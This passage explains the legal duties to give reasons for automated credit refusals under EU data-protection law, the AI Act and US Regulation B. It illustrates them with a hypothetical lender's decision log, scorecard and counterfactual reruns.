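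US evidence rules already favour records made at the time of a decision. The officer's note is a person's out-of-court statement, so it would normally be hearsay. The exception for business records applies if someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the decision, as part of regular business. An explanation the lender commissioned for the trial would not meet those conditions. An expert could still present it as an opinion, but the other side could then question the expert.

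### A person's right to reasons in Europe

The main European ruling on explaining scores, EU Court of Justice case C-203/22, arose after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet Austria refused to provide enough of it, partly on the ground of trade secrecy.

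In February 2025, the court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company could tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

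The words "actually applied" make the log important, because the lender has to know which model and rules it used on 12 March before it can explain them. A plausible account of how lenders usually assess risk would not meet this standard. Sending the applicant the raw log would not be enough either, because most people would not understand "default model version 2.3, 0.15".

A company can still protect trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal them, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude all trade secrets in advance. The lender might therefore be able to keep the exact limit of 0.12 secret from the applicant, but not from the authority.

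This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The lender might argue that the right doesn't apply because an officer confirmed the refusal of 12 March. However, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A confirmation that took two seconds would give the lender's argument little support.

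The applicant can also ask for the personal data in the log, including the score. In the *Pankki S* case of 2023, a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank asked who had looked at his data. The same court held that he was entitled to the date and purpose of each consultation, but not normally to the employees' names. The lender could similarly disclose that an officer confirmed the refusal at 10:41 without naming officer 27.

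Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers significant decisions that deployers base on the output of most systems listed in Annex III, if the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so an officer's confirmation would not rule it out. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

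It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect than when the logging duties do. Cuatrecasas says the postponement covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and Article 86 is in chapter IX, which has applied since August 2026. But the right under Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the provisions defining high-risk systems are postponed. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably face that objection, so the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

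### Adverse-action notices in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice that gives the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* explains that the notice must identify the "specific and principal reasons" for the decision. Under Regulation B, a lender also can't just cite its internal policy or state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and giving "R3 fired" as the reason would do both.

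The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer credit, had issued two circulars on how this applied to complex models. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders had to give specific reasons even if their model was too complex to explain. CFPB (2023) stated that lenders using AI could not tick a reason on a sample form if it did not accurately describe why they refused credit.

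The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* includes the second. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, one of the agency's stated reasons was that non-binding guidance creates no substantive rights. For the same reason, withdrawing the circulars could not remove the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

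The official commentary on Regulation B describes how to choose reasons from a scoring system. One accepted method compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Take the short scorecard that could replace the lender's model, and suppose those people have the averages below:

| Factor | Applicant's added risk | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
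| Missed payment | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| High card debt | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The missed payment has the larger difference, so it would come first in the notice. With a complex model, the lender needs another way to estimate each factor's effect, and feature attributions may rank the factors differently depending on the method and baseline. Under the commentary, lenders have some choice of method but can't omit a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

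### The reasons for the refusal of 12 March

A full answer to the applicant would combine material from several sources:

| Part of the answer | Source |
|---|---|
| The debt ratio was 35%, within the limit in R1 | Decision log and version 4 of the rules |
| The model estimated a 15% chance of default, and R3 requires refusal above 12% | Decision log and version 4 of the rules |
| An officer confirmed the refusal before the letter left | Review log and dispatch log |
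| Why the officer agreed | The officer's note, if there is one |
| Why the estimate was 15% | An explanation produced afterwards |
| What would have changed the result | New runs of model version 2.3 |

The first three rows explain how the lender got from the score to the letter. An applicant who received only those would know that the debt ratio wasn't the problem, which is useful, but not what to correct or improve. To find out, the lender can rerun the recorded application through version 2.3 and change one fact at a time. Suppose it gets these results:

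| Change to the application | New score | Result under R3 |
|---|---|---|
| No missed card payment | 0.09 | Not refused |
| Income 10% higher | 0.14 | Refused |
| A different postcode | 0.11 | Not refused |

The lender can now tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment, which is the kind of information the EU court suggested. But a different postcode would also have changed the result, so mentioning only the missed payment would be misleading and would hide something the applicant might want to challenge. The lender may be reluctant to admit that the postcode mattered, especially if postcodes in its area are closely linked to ethnicity.

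The lender should save these runs separately from the decision log, because the engine didn't use them when it refused the loan.

The applicant may reply that there was no missed payment. The log gives the source of each fact, so the lender can ask the credit bureau to check. If the bureau made a mistake, the original entry should stay as it is, because it correctly records what the engine received on 12 March. The lender would then enter the corrected data as a new application. The score would be 0.09, so R3 would no longer prevent approval.
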